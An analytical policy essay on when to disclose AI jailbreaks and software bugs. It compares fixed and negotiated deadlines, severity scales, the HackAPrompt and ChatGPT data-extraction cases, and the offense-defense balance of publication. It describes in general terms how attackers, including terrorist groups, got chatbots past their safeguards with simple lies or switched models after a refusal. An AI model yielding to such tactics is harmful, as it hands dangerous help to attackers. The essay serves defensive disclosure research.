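In the worked example, harm builds up day by day, so a fast fix limits the damage. But if a jailbreak yields usable instructions for a chemical weapon, an attacker needs it to work only once, and keeps the instructions even if the developer blocks the jailbreak the next morning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that attackers could use an openly published jailbreak to collect dangerous information from every affected model before the developers respond.

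Even a very small chance of a weapon attack can outweigh the benefit of immediate publication. In the example with r = 0.1, publishing immediately reduced harm by 26 units compared with 60 days of secrecy. If a successful weapon attack would do a million units of harm, publication does more harm than good once it raises the chance of such an attack by more than about 1 in 38,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, and a finder who guesses wrong can't undo the result. This is the best argument for delay, and it justifies an exception to any deadline that would force a finder to publish the method itself.

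The size of the possible loss also makes slow repair less acceptable. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding a flaw each day, there is a 45% chance that they will find it within 60 days, even if nobody publishes anything. Secrecy reduces the risk only for a while, so the developer has to use that time to protect users. In its proposals after the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the most severe kind of jailbreak, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A developer that can't block such a jailbreak could restrict the model's answers on the dangerous subject or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so the finder may have good reason never to publish the method.

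The exception should not cover every jailbreak that sounds alarming. Amazon's researchers had used their jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify software bugs and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a bug. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could identify the same bugs, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit code could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with other models was the right test, because the danger of a jailbreak depends on what it gives an attacker beyond what other tools already offer. If that gain is close to nothing, publishing the method adds little risk.

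Finders can withhold the method without staying completely silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality agreements that cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. Current agreements are much broader. Anthropic's bars bounty programme participants from revealing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications.

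### When silence misleads people

Delay can harm users who rely on a claim that the finder knows is false. Suppose a hospital is choosing a chatbot to summarise patients' letters. The developer advertises that no outsider can extract documents from it. Two weeks earlier, a finder reported a way to do that and agreed to a 90-day embargo. The hospital signs the contract and uploads its records. It could have protected its patients by waiting or choosing another product, but the embargo kept it from learning that it should.

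The case for delay assumes that people are already exposed and can't do much about it, but the hospital wasn't exposed until it believed the advertisement. Every customer who signs up during an embargo adds to the harm in the same way. The worked example omits this added harm because it holds the number of users fixed.

Developers have some reason to let such claims stand. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast that their models have withstood outside testing, and that admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. When the people who found a jailbreak have signed confidentiality agreements, neither customers nor lawmakers can tell how reliable the company's claim is. Even an honest claim can go out of date. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If a tester bound by a confidentiality agreement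 had found one the following week, readers of that page could not have known.

Public claims by finders can mislead people as well. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X that supposedly showed Fable 5 giving useful information about explosives and other sensitive subjects. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because screenshots don't show how much the answers would help an attacker.

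A finder can correct a false assurance without publishing the method. The hospital needed to know only that someone had extracted documents, which versions were affected, and when the developer found out. But a developer that can dismiss screenshots can also dismiss a statement without evidence, so the hospital would probably need confirmation from someone independent who had seen the method work.

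## Fixed deadlines compared with negotiated timing

How long an embargo keeps a customer like the hospital uninformed depends on who can move the publication date. Under a fixed rule, nobody can move it except in a few cases that the finder has announced beforehand. Under negotiated timing, the finder and the developer agree on a date for each flaw and can change it later.

Negotiation can account for how much flaws differ in danger and repair time, so it looks more sensible than a fixed deadline. But it can also lead to repeated delays, because each request for a little more time nearly always looks reasonable on its own. In the worked example about delay, a public flaw did users 2.4 units of harm a day, and a secret one did at most 1. Suppose that on day 30 the developer asks for ten more days. Publishing on schedule would do users 24 units of harm before the fix arrives, while waiting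 would do at most 10, so a finder who cares about users agrees. On day 40 the developer asks again and the finder agrees for the same reason, so a developer that expects this has little reason to hurry.

A finder can convince the next developer that a deadline is firm only by refusing an extension now, even if the extension would have helped users. Project Zero benefits from this later because it reports bugs to the same vendors year after year, but someone who reports only one jailbreak does not. That person may do better to report through CERT/CC, because developers know they will face its 45-day limit again.

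A fixed deadline also protects the finder from suspicion of favoritism. Google competes with many of the vendors that receive Project Zero's reports. If the team negotiated the timing of each disclosure, Apple or Microsoft could reasonably ask whether a competitor had been given more time.

Fixed deadlines handle unusual flaws badly, and even strict finders make exceptions. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 bugs. It waited 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of processors rather than in a single program. Before adopting deadlines, the team's researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. They recall that many fixes took over six months and that some never came. Their recollection is not a controlled comparison, but it is what the extension example would lead us to expect.

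### Three policies for software bugs

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule with "Full X", under which it publishes a bug X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is now 90, and it falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

The change is harsher for only some vendors. Under the old rule, a bug that a vendor fixed on day 20 became public on day 50. It now becomes public on day 90, so users have longer to install the fix. A bug fixed on day 83 used to become public on day 113, but it now becomes public on day 90, which leaves users only a week to install the fix. Once X is 30, a vendor will have to finish the fix by day 20 to give users even ten days.

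Project Zero has also abolished its 14-day grace period. By its count, of 1,927 bugs since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the other 60, about 3%, without a fix. If vendors had worked at the same speed under the new rule, it would have published 298 unfixed bugs, or 15%. Some vendors probably took the extra two weeks only because they were available, so the figure might have been lower.

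*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives three reasons for the change, all connected with language models. First, attackers find and exploit bugs faster, and several parties are more likely to find the same one. Second, attackers can work out a bug from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for 30 days after a fix creates "a false sense of secrecy". Third, Project Zero now finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves it too little time to negotiate over each.

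Google's reward programme for outside researchers receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023, which offers some support for the first reason. But without the total number of reports, we can't tell what share of bugs are found by more than one person.

The third reason explains the policy's most unusual feature, that the disclosure date no longer depends on whether the vendor has fixed the bug. Silvanovich writes that the team often had to contact a vendor several times about a single bug before they agreed on whether it was fixed. The team will still check fixes and tell the vendor if one is incomplete.

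Three remaining exceptions lead to earlier publication. Google's separate seven-day policy covers bugs that attackers are already using, Project Zero may publish details that somebody else has made public, and it will publish early if the vendor asks. Only rare exceptions like those made for Spectre and Meltdown, which the team says it will continue to grant, delay publication.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For bugs that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity, and to 45 for all others. Anthropic argues that the old norms relied on two assumptions that are no longer true: that people fixed bugs at human speed, and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug.

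Anthropic's limit is shorter than Project Zero's but much less strict. Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires changing a technical standard. It also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a vendor fixes a serious bug on day 28, those details would normally appear around day 58, whereas Project Zero's final rule would release them on day 30.

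Anthropic has been flexible with its old deadline. About three weeks after the company launched its public list of findings, VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being listed. In its November announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some serious bugs it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. It may have been right to spare overloaded maintainers, but anyone who received one of those reports has learned that the deadline can be extended.

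OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) covers bugs that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software and states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the bug, if the vendor can't be reached or has not acted with "appropriate diligence", if the law requires publication, or if publication is essential to protect people. OpenAI decides what counts as diligence, so a vendor can't know in advance how long it has.

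| Finder of the software bug | Time before publication | More time for the vendor | If attackers are using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 (February 2027), then 30 (January 2028) | In rare cases | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if serious, 45 if not | 14 days on request, longer for hard repairs | 7 days, possibly 7 more |
| OpenAI | No set period | Usually until the vendor consents | May publish without consent |

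A rule can also set fixed timing without setting a deadline. Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its reward programme from 1 December 2026 if they earned at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after fixing the bug. The timing is predictable once a fix exists, but if Google never fixes the bug, the 30 days never start.

### What the vendors feared

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports before setting the schedule. They worried mainly that an immediate change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still speeding up their processes. Project Zero accepted this, so the 30-day limit does not take effect until 2028. Silvanovich concedes that embargoes still have some short-term benefit, though it is declining.

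Project Zero had a stronger answer in July 2025, when it explained the old rule. It argued that publishing a few unfixed bugs barely helps attackers, because a typical report covers only one of the several bugs a real attack needs, and turning that bug into an attack takes a lot more work. The new policy rests on the claim that language models have made this work faster. If so, a missed deadline now does more harm than it did in 2025, and a shorter limit will probably cause more missed deadlines.

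The second worry, which Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys also reported, was that vendors would fix a bug with a deadline before a more serious bug without one. Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors did this, and hoped that once more researchers set deadlines, vendors would go back to ranking bugs by their impact. That could work for a vendor able to fix nearly everything in time. An overloaded vendor would still miss some deadlines, although it could choose which ones to miss.

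The vendors also warned that some companies would give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. The gradual schedule is meant to prevent that, but its success depends on maintainers' capacity, and the evidence on that is mixed so far. Milenkovic called the vendors' objection "a fair response, but the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. This exaggerates the alternative, since the vendors already had a 90-day deadline and were objecting to a sudden cut. The share of bugs that vendors fix in time after each reduction will be a better test. If it falls sharply in February 2027 and doesn't recover, the vendors' third worry was justified.

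### Whether severity should change the date

Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious bugs. Silvanovich rejects this approach because a bug's severity affects how much harm it does to users but not how likely attackers are to find it.

Her argument holds if the only question is whether to publish now or wait. Multiply every harm in the worked example by four, and the option that was best before is still best. It fails once the cost of repair matters as well. In the simplified repair example, a fix finished on day t cost 3600/t. If a secret flaw does s units of harm a day, the total cost is 3600/t + st, which is lowest when:

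t = 60/√s

The best day for the repair is day 60 for s = 1 and day 30 for s = 4. A flaw that does four times the harm justifies paying for a repair in half the time, even if nobody is more likely to find it. Attackers may also search hardest for the bugs most useful to them, in which case severity and discovery are not independent.

This favours Anthropic's tiers, if someone can rate severity fairly and without much effort. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree, so a maintainer who wants more time has a reason to call a high-severity bug medium, though this gains only 15 days. Project Zero would gain less from tiers because it reports only bugs of substantial severity, while Anthropic has reported thousands of all kinds. Some products have several new bugs a week, and arguing over the severity of each would bring back the negotiation that Project Zero wanted to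 end.

The most dangerous jailbreaks should be treated in the opposite way from Anthropic's tiers, at least in publishing the method. If a prompt yields usable instructions for a chemical weapon, its severity is a reason both to demand protection within days and to withhold the prompt after 30 days. Software policies can use one date for both protection and publication because the vendor can usually produce a fix that makes publication fairly safe.

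### From software bugs to jailbreaks

Project Zero's three reasons don't apply equally to AI models. Faster rediscovery is plausible for jailbreaks, but nobody has measured it. The point about patches hardly applies to a hosted model, because its developer doesn't publish patches. The difficulty of agreeing on whether a flaw is fixed applies more strongly.

Publishing on a fixed date, whether or not the flaw has been repaired, would therefore spare finders and AI developers an argument that neither can settle. It would also be riskier than it is for software, because a published jailbreak is usually ready to use. Project Zero's old reassurance that attackers must do further work doesn't apply here.

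Anthropic chose negotiated timing for its own model, Fable 5. In early July 2026, it opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of the model. The programme has the unusually open terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, but finders must still coordinate the timing of publication with the company.

A finder's right to publish is worth less without a date, because if Anthropic and the finder disagree about whether a new filter is good enough, the finder has to decide alone when coordination has failed. Anthropic's 30-day limit for software bugs doesn't apply to jailbreaks. Even if a jailbreak has no patch date to plan around, as Anthropic could argue, the company could still promise a default date that would apply unless both sides agreed to change it.

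### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale along with the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on the same four qualities as in the Frontier Model Forum's November draft: capability gain (beyond the tools attackers already have), breadth, ease of weaponisation (for someone who already knows the method) and discoverability.

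Assessors add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it.

In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that removes a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and one that produces an attack example found in common tutorials is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A third example involves Log4Shell, a serious software bug that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the bug just before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the bug.

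The level alone would be a poor way to set publication dates. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth, 3 for ease and 0 for discoverability, because it took a specialist months to find. Another scores 2, 2 and 3 on the first three axes and 4 for discoverability, because it is all over social media. Both add up to 11. An embargo could protect users from the first for months, but it could not keep the second secret.

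Publication would also change the score. A jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability, but the same jailbreak gets the maximum score the day after it is published. If developers got less time for higher levels, as under Anthropic's software policy, a jailbreak with no fix expected soon could move up a level for that reason and get a shorter deadline.

The separate scores would be more useful. Discoverability is a rough guide to how long a flaw will stay secret, so a high score is a reason to keep the embargo short. Capability gain and breadth indicate how much harm the published method could do, so high scores on those are a reason to withhold details. If the capability gain falls to zero, as in the Log4Shell example, the finder could publish everything early. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it would not help with leaked documents, biased answers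 or biological weapons.

Someone also has to score each flaw, and both the developer and the finder have an interest in the result. The developer will prefer a low score if a high one means a short deadline, but may prefer a high score if it keeps the method secret. Finders gain reputation, and sometimes money, from a high score. The companies drafting the scale and the members of the Frontier Model Forum also sell models that others would score with it.

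An independent assessor would be better placed to do the scoring, such as the appeal panel that Cattell and colleagues propose or Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse. Capability gain is the easiest axis for outsiders to check because they can compare the model with others, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. The assessor should also have a time limit. If the default date stands until the score arrives, neither side can use the scoring to stall.

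### A 90-day deadline for ChatGPT

Researchers have applied a fixed disclosure deadline to a flaw in a public model at least once. On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discovered that they could make ChatGPT output passages from its training data, some of which contained personal information. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. In early December, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was responding to the researchers' prompt with a warning that the request might violate OpenAI's terms.

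The researchers argued that a developer can easily block a particular prompt, but this doesn't fix the underlying flaw, because the model has still memorised the data and someone may find another way to extract it. The deadline was a fixed date, so it didn't require OpenAI and the researchers to agree that the flaw had been fully repaired, and they might never have reached that agreement.

The case, which involves a model OpenAI has long since replaced, is weak evidence about speed because outsiders can't tell from the dates whether the deadline made OpenAI work faster. Deadline policies also have a gap when the period starts with the report, because they don't limit how long the finder takes to report the flaw. Here the researchers took 50 days, so the public waited 140 days in all.

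### Publishing in stages

A finder can also publish in stages, instead of publishing everything on a set date or not publishing at all. The finder would first announce that a flaw exists, then name the affected models, then describe the flaw in general terms, and release the full details last or never. Willis introduced the first stage for Project Zero's software bugs, but those announcements also name the vendor and product.

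Some stages of disclosure can have fixed dates and others negotiated ones. For a jailbreak, the fixed dates might, purely as an illustration, require the finder to announce the report after a week, list the affected versions after 30 days and describe the type of harm after 60. The finder and the developer would negotiate only when to release the prompt. The developer could then no longer hide the flaw by delaying its repair, and the finder could hold back the prompt without leaving the public uninformed.

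The gaps between stages matter. The hospital signed its contract two weeks after the report, so under the timetable above it would have learned six weeks too late that the flaw exposed documents. For flaws that leak data, the general description should come almost at once.

That speed carries a risk, because a description also tells attackers what to look for. If others find a flaw at a rate of 0.01 a day and a description triples that rate, the chance that someone else finds it within the next 60 days rises from 45% to 83%. Project Zero considers an announcement harmless if it only names a component of Android, because everyone knows that complex software has bugs. The same is probably true of a notice that a named model has a jailbreak, but less so of one that identifies the weakness. The developer can reduce the risk by adding a rough filter before the description appears.

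Early notices are also hard to verify, since anyone can claim to have broken a model. A finder can publish a hash of the full report, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the report if the finder adds some random characters to the text so that others can't guess its contents. When the report comes out, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the finder wrote exactly that text before the first notice, although this doesn't prove that the jailbreak works.

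For most jailbreaks, the last stage can follow once the developer has blocked the method and an outsider has tested the block. The finder may decide never to release a method that gives real help with a weapon, or one that will always work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The earlier stages can still go ahead on their fixed dates.

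## What open findings teach, and whom

A finder who never releases a jailbreak prompt keeps it from attackers, but also from people who could learn from it. With the prompt, other researchers could check the finding and build on it, and companies could test their own safeguards. Even without it, a description of the flaw could teach students how models fail and help customers judge how far to trust a product. These groups need different amounts of detail, and some can wait much longer than others, although supporters of open publication often count all of these uses as education.

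### What researchers and defenders did with published attacks

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a worldwide competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to make three language models disobey their instructions. Each of the ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translation, and participants had to make it print a harmless set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers chose these goals so that they could score entries automatically and avoid producing dangerous material. They had followed what they considered best practice and thought the challenges were robust, but participants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the last one, which accepted only emojis.

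The organisers published two datasets. One contains 41,596 prompts entered in the contest, of which 83.2% worked. The other contains 560,161 attempts from the practice page, of which 7.7% worked.

Two years later, *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) reused the practice attempts to build filters that recognise prompt injection. It replaced the contest's target phrase with random strings of letters and digits, presumably to keep the filters from just learning to spot the phrase. This work needed the prompts themselves, because nobody can train a filter on a summary of them. But the prompts date from 2023 and targeted models that are now obsolete, so a filter that catches them may miss current attacks.

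Outsiders can also check a result when its numbers are published. HackAPrompt's breakdown of success by model is labelled as covering contest entries, but its totals exactly match the practice data. A reader who trusted the label would conclude that only 7% or 8% of contest entries worked.

*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) built on Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants wrote innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. The challenge had collected 6,105 prompts, or 3,748 without duplicates. The researchers chose 250 for each of four kinds of failure (bias, hate, sexual content and violence) and used these 1,000 prompts as the basis for experiments in which AI helps people write new tests. They also relied on notes in which participants explained their strategies, so both the exact prompts and the reasoning behind them were useful.

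Other defenders need only a list of known techniques and a way to run them. For its 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI used techniques that were already public to find hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. If the people who discovered those techniques had kept them secret, FAR.AI would have had to invent its own attacks, which the developers could have dismissed more easily as unusual.

### What students and the public need

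People can learn a lot about a model's weaknesses by attacking it, even if nobody publishes the results. HackAPrompt's practice page recorded about 200 attempts per participant, and more than nine in ten of those attempts failed. In August 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to break models from eight companies. They learned from their own attempts months before the findings were due to be published. The Associated Press reported at the time that the organisers did not plan to release them until about February 2024.

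A second DEF CON event, in August 2024, was closer to the reporting procedure that Cattell and colleagues had proposed and planned to try. 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and could earn money by showing that its documentation needed correcting. They learned to show that a model's behaviour differed from its developer's description, which takes more work than producing one bad answer.

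Students who learn about a flaw afterwards need a well-organised account of what went wrong. Software has the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue that groups bugs by underlying cause. Cattell and colleagues point out that it was formally established in the mid-2000s, years after the CVE list of individual bugs began in 1999, and that machine learning still has no agreed equivalent. Schulhoff and colleagues offer a classification of the attacks in their data. For most teaching, a class of failure, its probable cause and an example with a harmless target would be enough. A working prompt for a current model would make the lesson more vivid, but students would learn the same principle from an old prompt.

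Customers need less technical detail but more information about particular products. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that testers update public leaderboards of model performance within hours of a release, while developers run safety tests privately and need not publish the results. It also notes that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Classified results may help the government, but they won't be available to customers such as a hospital choosing a chatbot.

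Outside tests can fill part of this gap. In *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, Kitson (October 2026) reported that the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 AI systems with hundreds of prompts imitating people organising terrorist activities, and judged that 60% of the systems failed. Customers can learn from this that failure is common, but they need results for a named product and version to decide whether to buy it.

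Customers also need to know what a score measures. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* cites another result from Tech Against Terrorism's tests, in which models refused 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. The first figure is the share of systems that failed and this one is the share of prompts refused, so comparing them can't show whether safeguards improved between the two reports. None of this requires publishing the prompts, although independent experts should be able to inspect them.

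### Publishing at all and publishing soon

HackAPrompt is good evidence that open data can be useful, but it does little to show that finders should publish quickly. Some of its records date from May 2023, the paper appeared that November, and researchers were still using the data in December 2025. A 90-day embargo would have covered less than a tenth of those 31 months. The DEF CON findings also kept their value for teaching, even though participants and companies had to wait half a year for them.

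Delay harms defenders more, because attacks change. If the filter that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months got worse at a steady rate, it was missing about 2% of jailbreaks after three months. A typical embargo probably does less harm than that, since an embargo on one flaw doesn't stop defenders from learning about others. The developer can also train on the new prompt as soon as the finder reports it privately. The defenders who lose out are those who get no private report, such as the makers of separate filters and small companies that build on the model.

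Researchers who want to replicate a finding on a hosted model have the strongest reason to want it published early, because they can't reproduce the problem once the developer has changed the model. If the finder publishes only after the fix, readers have to trust the finder or the developer. An independent tester could repeat the experiment during the embargo and publish a statement with the paper, or developers could keep old versions available to approved researchers. Neither remedy requires publishing a working jailbreak. This is rarely a problem for open-weight models, because anyone can keep the old files.

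Early notice also helps the public, because people are making decisions now. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an auditor certified as free of demographic bias but that later proved to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know soon so they can change how they use the model. They don't need the full set of test inputs, though a statistician checking the claim would.

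Education is a good reason to set a date for publicly describing a flaw, but a much weaker reason to release the exact prompt on that date. It still gives finders a reason to want some date for the full details, even a late one. People can still learn from the details a year later, but if publication depends on the developer's consent, the details may never be published.

### What attackers learn

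Defenders and attackers often want the same information. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter to explain why. Telling the developer about one spam email that the filter missed achieves little, and even reporting thousands may only add to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy method for getting past the filter, which a spammer would also want.

Having contestants elicit a harmless set phrase only partly solves this problem. The answers that HackAPrompt participants obtained didn't endanger the public, but Schulhoff and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the same techniques to get harmful text or leaked data.

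Some attackers may collect published reports systematically. On a security mailing list in May 2026, someone posting as ROI AI claimed that one of the best uses of language models was gathering reports from "reckless engineers" who describe software bugs in public. Another member, Jacob Bachmeyer, suspected that the poster was a machine promoting a product. The method is plausible, but the post is poor evidence that it works.

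In their case for better reporting channels, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the most alarming example, a report that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The report comes from a study by Antonia Juelich, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria.

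Former members of one faction said that foreign operatives visited between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. At one session, 30 to 50 leaders and fighters reportedly learned how to prompt chatbots and get around their restrictions. The trainers also gave out laptops and helped when a model refused to answer. Members of a rival faction described training from different contacts. Both factions set up specialist units to query the models and pass the answers to commanders.

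The interviews are fairly strong evidence that this training took place, because people from two rival factions gave similar accounts, but they are weaker evidence about its effects. Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and the 57 interviews were with only 27 people, so they are not all independent. News reports such as *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) are based on the same study, so they don't confirm it independently.

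HSToday reports that the study did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks. ASIS International quotes a passage saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could have. That passage compares several improvements with one, so it doesn't contradict HSToday's summary. Most of the group's AI use took place in 2024, and the study did not test whether the same methods work against newer safeguards.

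Nothing in these accounts shows that the trainers learned from published research. They may have, but some of their methods didn't require it. One commander said that users could get past restrictions with a simple lie about why they wanted the information. If one model still refused, they tried another.

Google describes attackers who posed as students or researchers to get past its safeguards. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, warns that ordinary conversation is often enough. Keeping a sophisticated jailbreak secret does not stop attackers who already succeed with such simple methods. Secrecy could matter more if developers learn to block those methods and attackers have to look for better ones.

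Attackers also teach one another. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek news report relaying Al Jazeera, says researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated an online forum where Islamic State supporters exchanged instructions for bypassing safeguards. This supports both sides. Publishing a method that is already circulating in the forum does less additional harm, but members of such a forum can also pass a newly published method to people who would never read a research paper.

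Even a government's resources don't guarantee that its hackers will invent their own jailbreaks. TechTarget, covering Google's research on misuse of Gemini during 2024, reports that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries misused the chatbot but failed to find new techniques or vulnerabilities.

### When publication helps defence more than attack

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out conditions for deciding whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019 because the company feared misuse. Critics argued that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to make that point. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides had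 borrowed their arguments from software security, and asked whether those arguments applied to AI research.

Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers gain from a publication. They gain little if they would have discovered the method themselves or heard about it from other attackers, or if they can't understand or use it. Those who gain most have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

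Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Each expert among them has a 90% chance of finding a certain jailbreak unaided, each hobbyist 10% and each novice 1%. A general description of the jailbreak would let every expert and half of the hobbyists work it out but wouldn't help the novices, while all 1,000 people could use the exact prompt.

| Attackers | Total | Have the jailbreak without publication | With a general description | With the exact prompt |
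|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Hobbyists | 90 | 9 | 45 | 90 |
| Novices | 900 | 9 | 9 | 900 |
| All | 1,000 | 27 | 64 | 1,000 |

The general description gives the jailbreak to 37 more people, nearly all of them hobbyists, while the exact prompt gives it to 973 more, mostly novices. Real attackers don't all read the same papers, so the true numbers would be lower, but the level of detail would still matter. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar effect in software, where exploit code makes attacks possible for people with very little skill.

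In their disclosure statement, Zou and colleagues defended publication partly on the grounds that a capable team would find the flaw anyway. In the example, this may be true of the ten experts, but that gives little reason to think the other 990 people would find it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone. They also reject the excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

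Publishing a flaw helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, can understand it, and have people to work on it. An effective fix must also exist, and the people at risk must be able to get it cheaply. Software bugs often meet these conditions, because a vendor can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though what he did was normal in his own field, computer security.

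Jailbreaks for hosted models are like software bugs in that the developer can add a filter for everyone at once. But a private report gives the developer the same knowledge as publication would, without giving it to attackers. Publishing therefore adds defensive value only by informing others, including rival developers the finder did not reach, downstream companies, and researchers who might design a better filter. That value could be large for a new class of attack, but it is probably small for a variation on a known technique.

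Nobody can replace the copies of an open-weight model that attackers keep, so publishing the exact prompt that exploits a flaw helps those attackers for as long as they have the files. Publishing the flaw's general cause may still help developers avoid the same weakness in the next model, so the case for describing the flaw remains fairly strong.

Attackers can learn from defensive research too. The makers of Grover, a model built to imitate fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to screen out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. Attackers could use a published jailbreak filter the same way, discarding every prompt it catches before trying the rest on a real product. This is a reason to publish how well a filter performs without always releasing the filter itself.

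Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. This reason applies less to jailbreaks, because the developer can change the product. Their paper also predates public chatbots and doesn't measure any of its conditions, so it is more useful for identifying questions about jailbreaks than for answering them.

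Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, so their calculation omits much of the educational value discussed in this section. A publication that slightly helps attackers could still be worthwhile if thousands of engineers learn from it or if it corrects a false claim about a product. They also mention ways to improve the balance, such as sharing some material only among researchers or publishing defensive tools with the finding.

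### How conference dates affect disclosure

Academic researchers also face submission dates, which are unrelated to how quickly a developer can repair a flaw. Security conferences have rules to limit the harm this can cause. In its 2025 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences, treated 45 to 90 days' notice before publication as consistent with authors' ethical duties and allowed longer embargoes only in exceptional situations. Authors could submit a paper before telling the developer if they explained what they had done or planned to do about the flaw.

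The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading conference, required papers for its 2025 meeting to discuss ethics. It also expected authors to share their data and code by default, or explain why they couldn't. Sharing helps others replicate a finding, but the data for a jailbreak may be a list of working prompts. An author with a good reason to withhold them has to persuade reviewers that the result is credible without them.

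Machine-learning conferences pay less attention to advance notice to developers. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest, covered reproducibility, possible misuse and safeguards for risky releases. It set no minimum period for warning a developer and did not require authors to agree on a publication date with the company.

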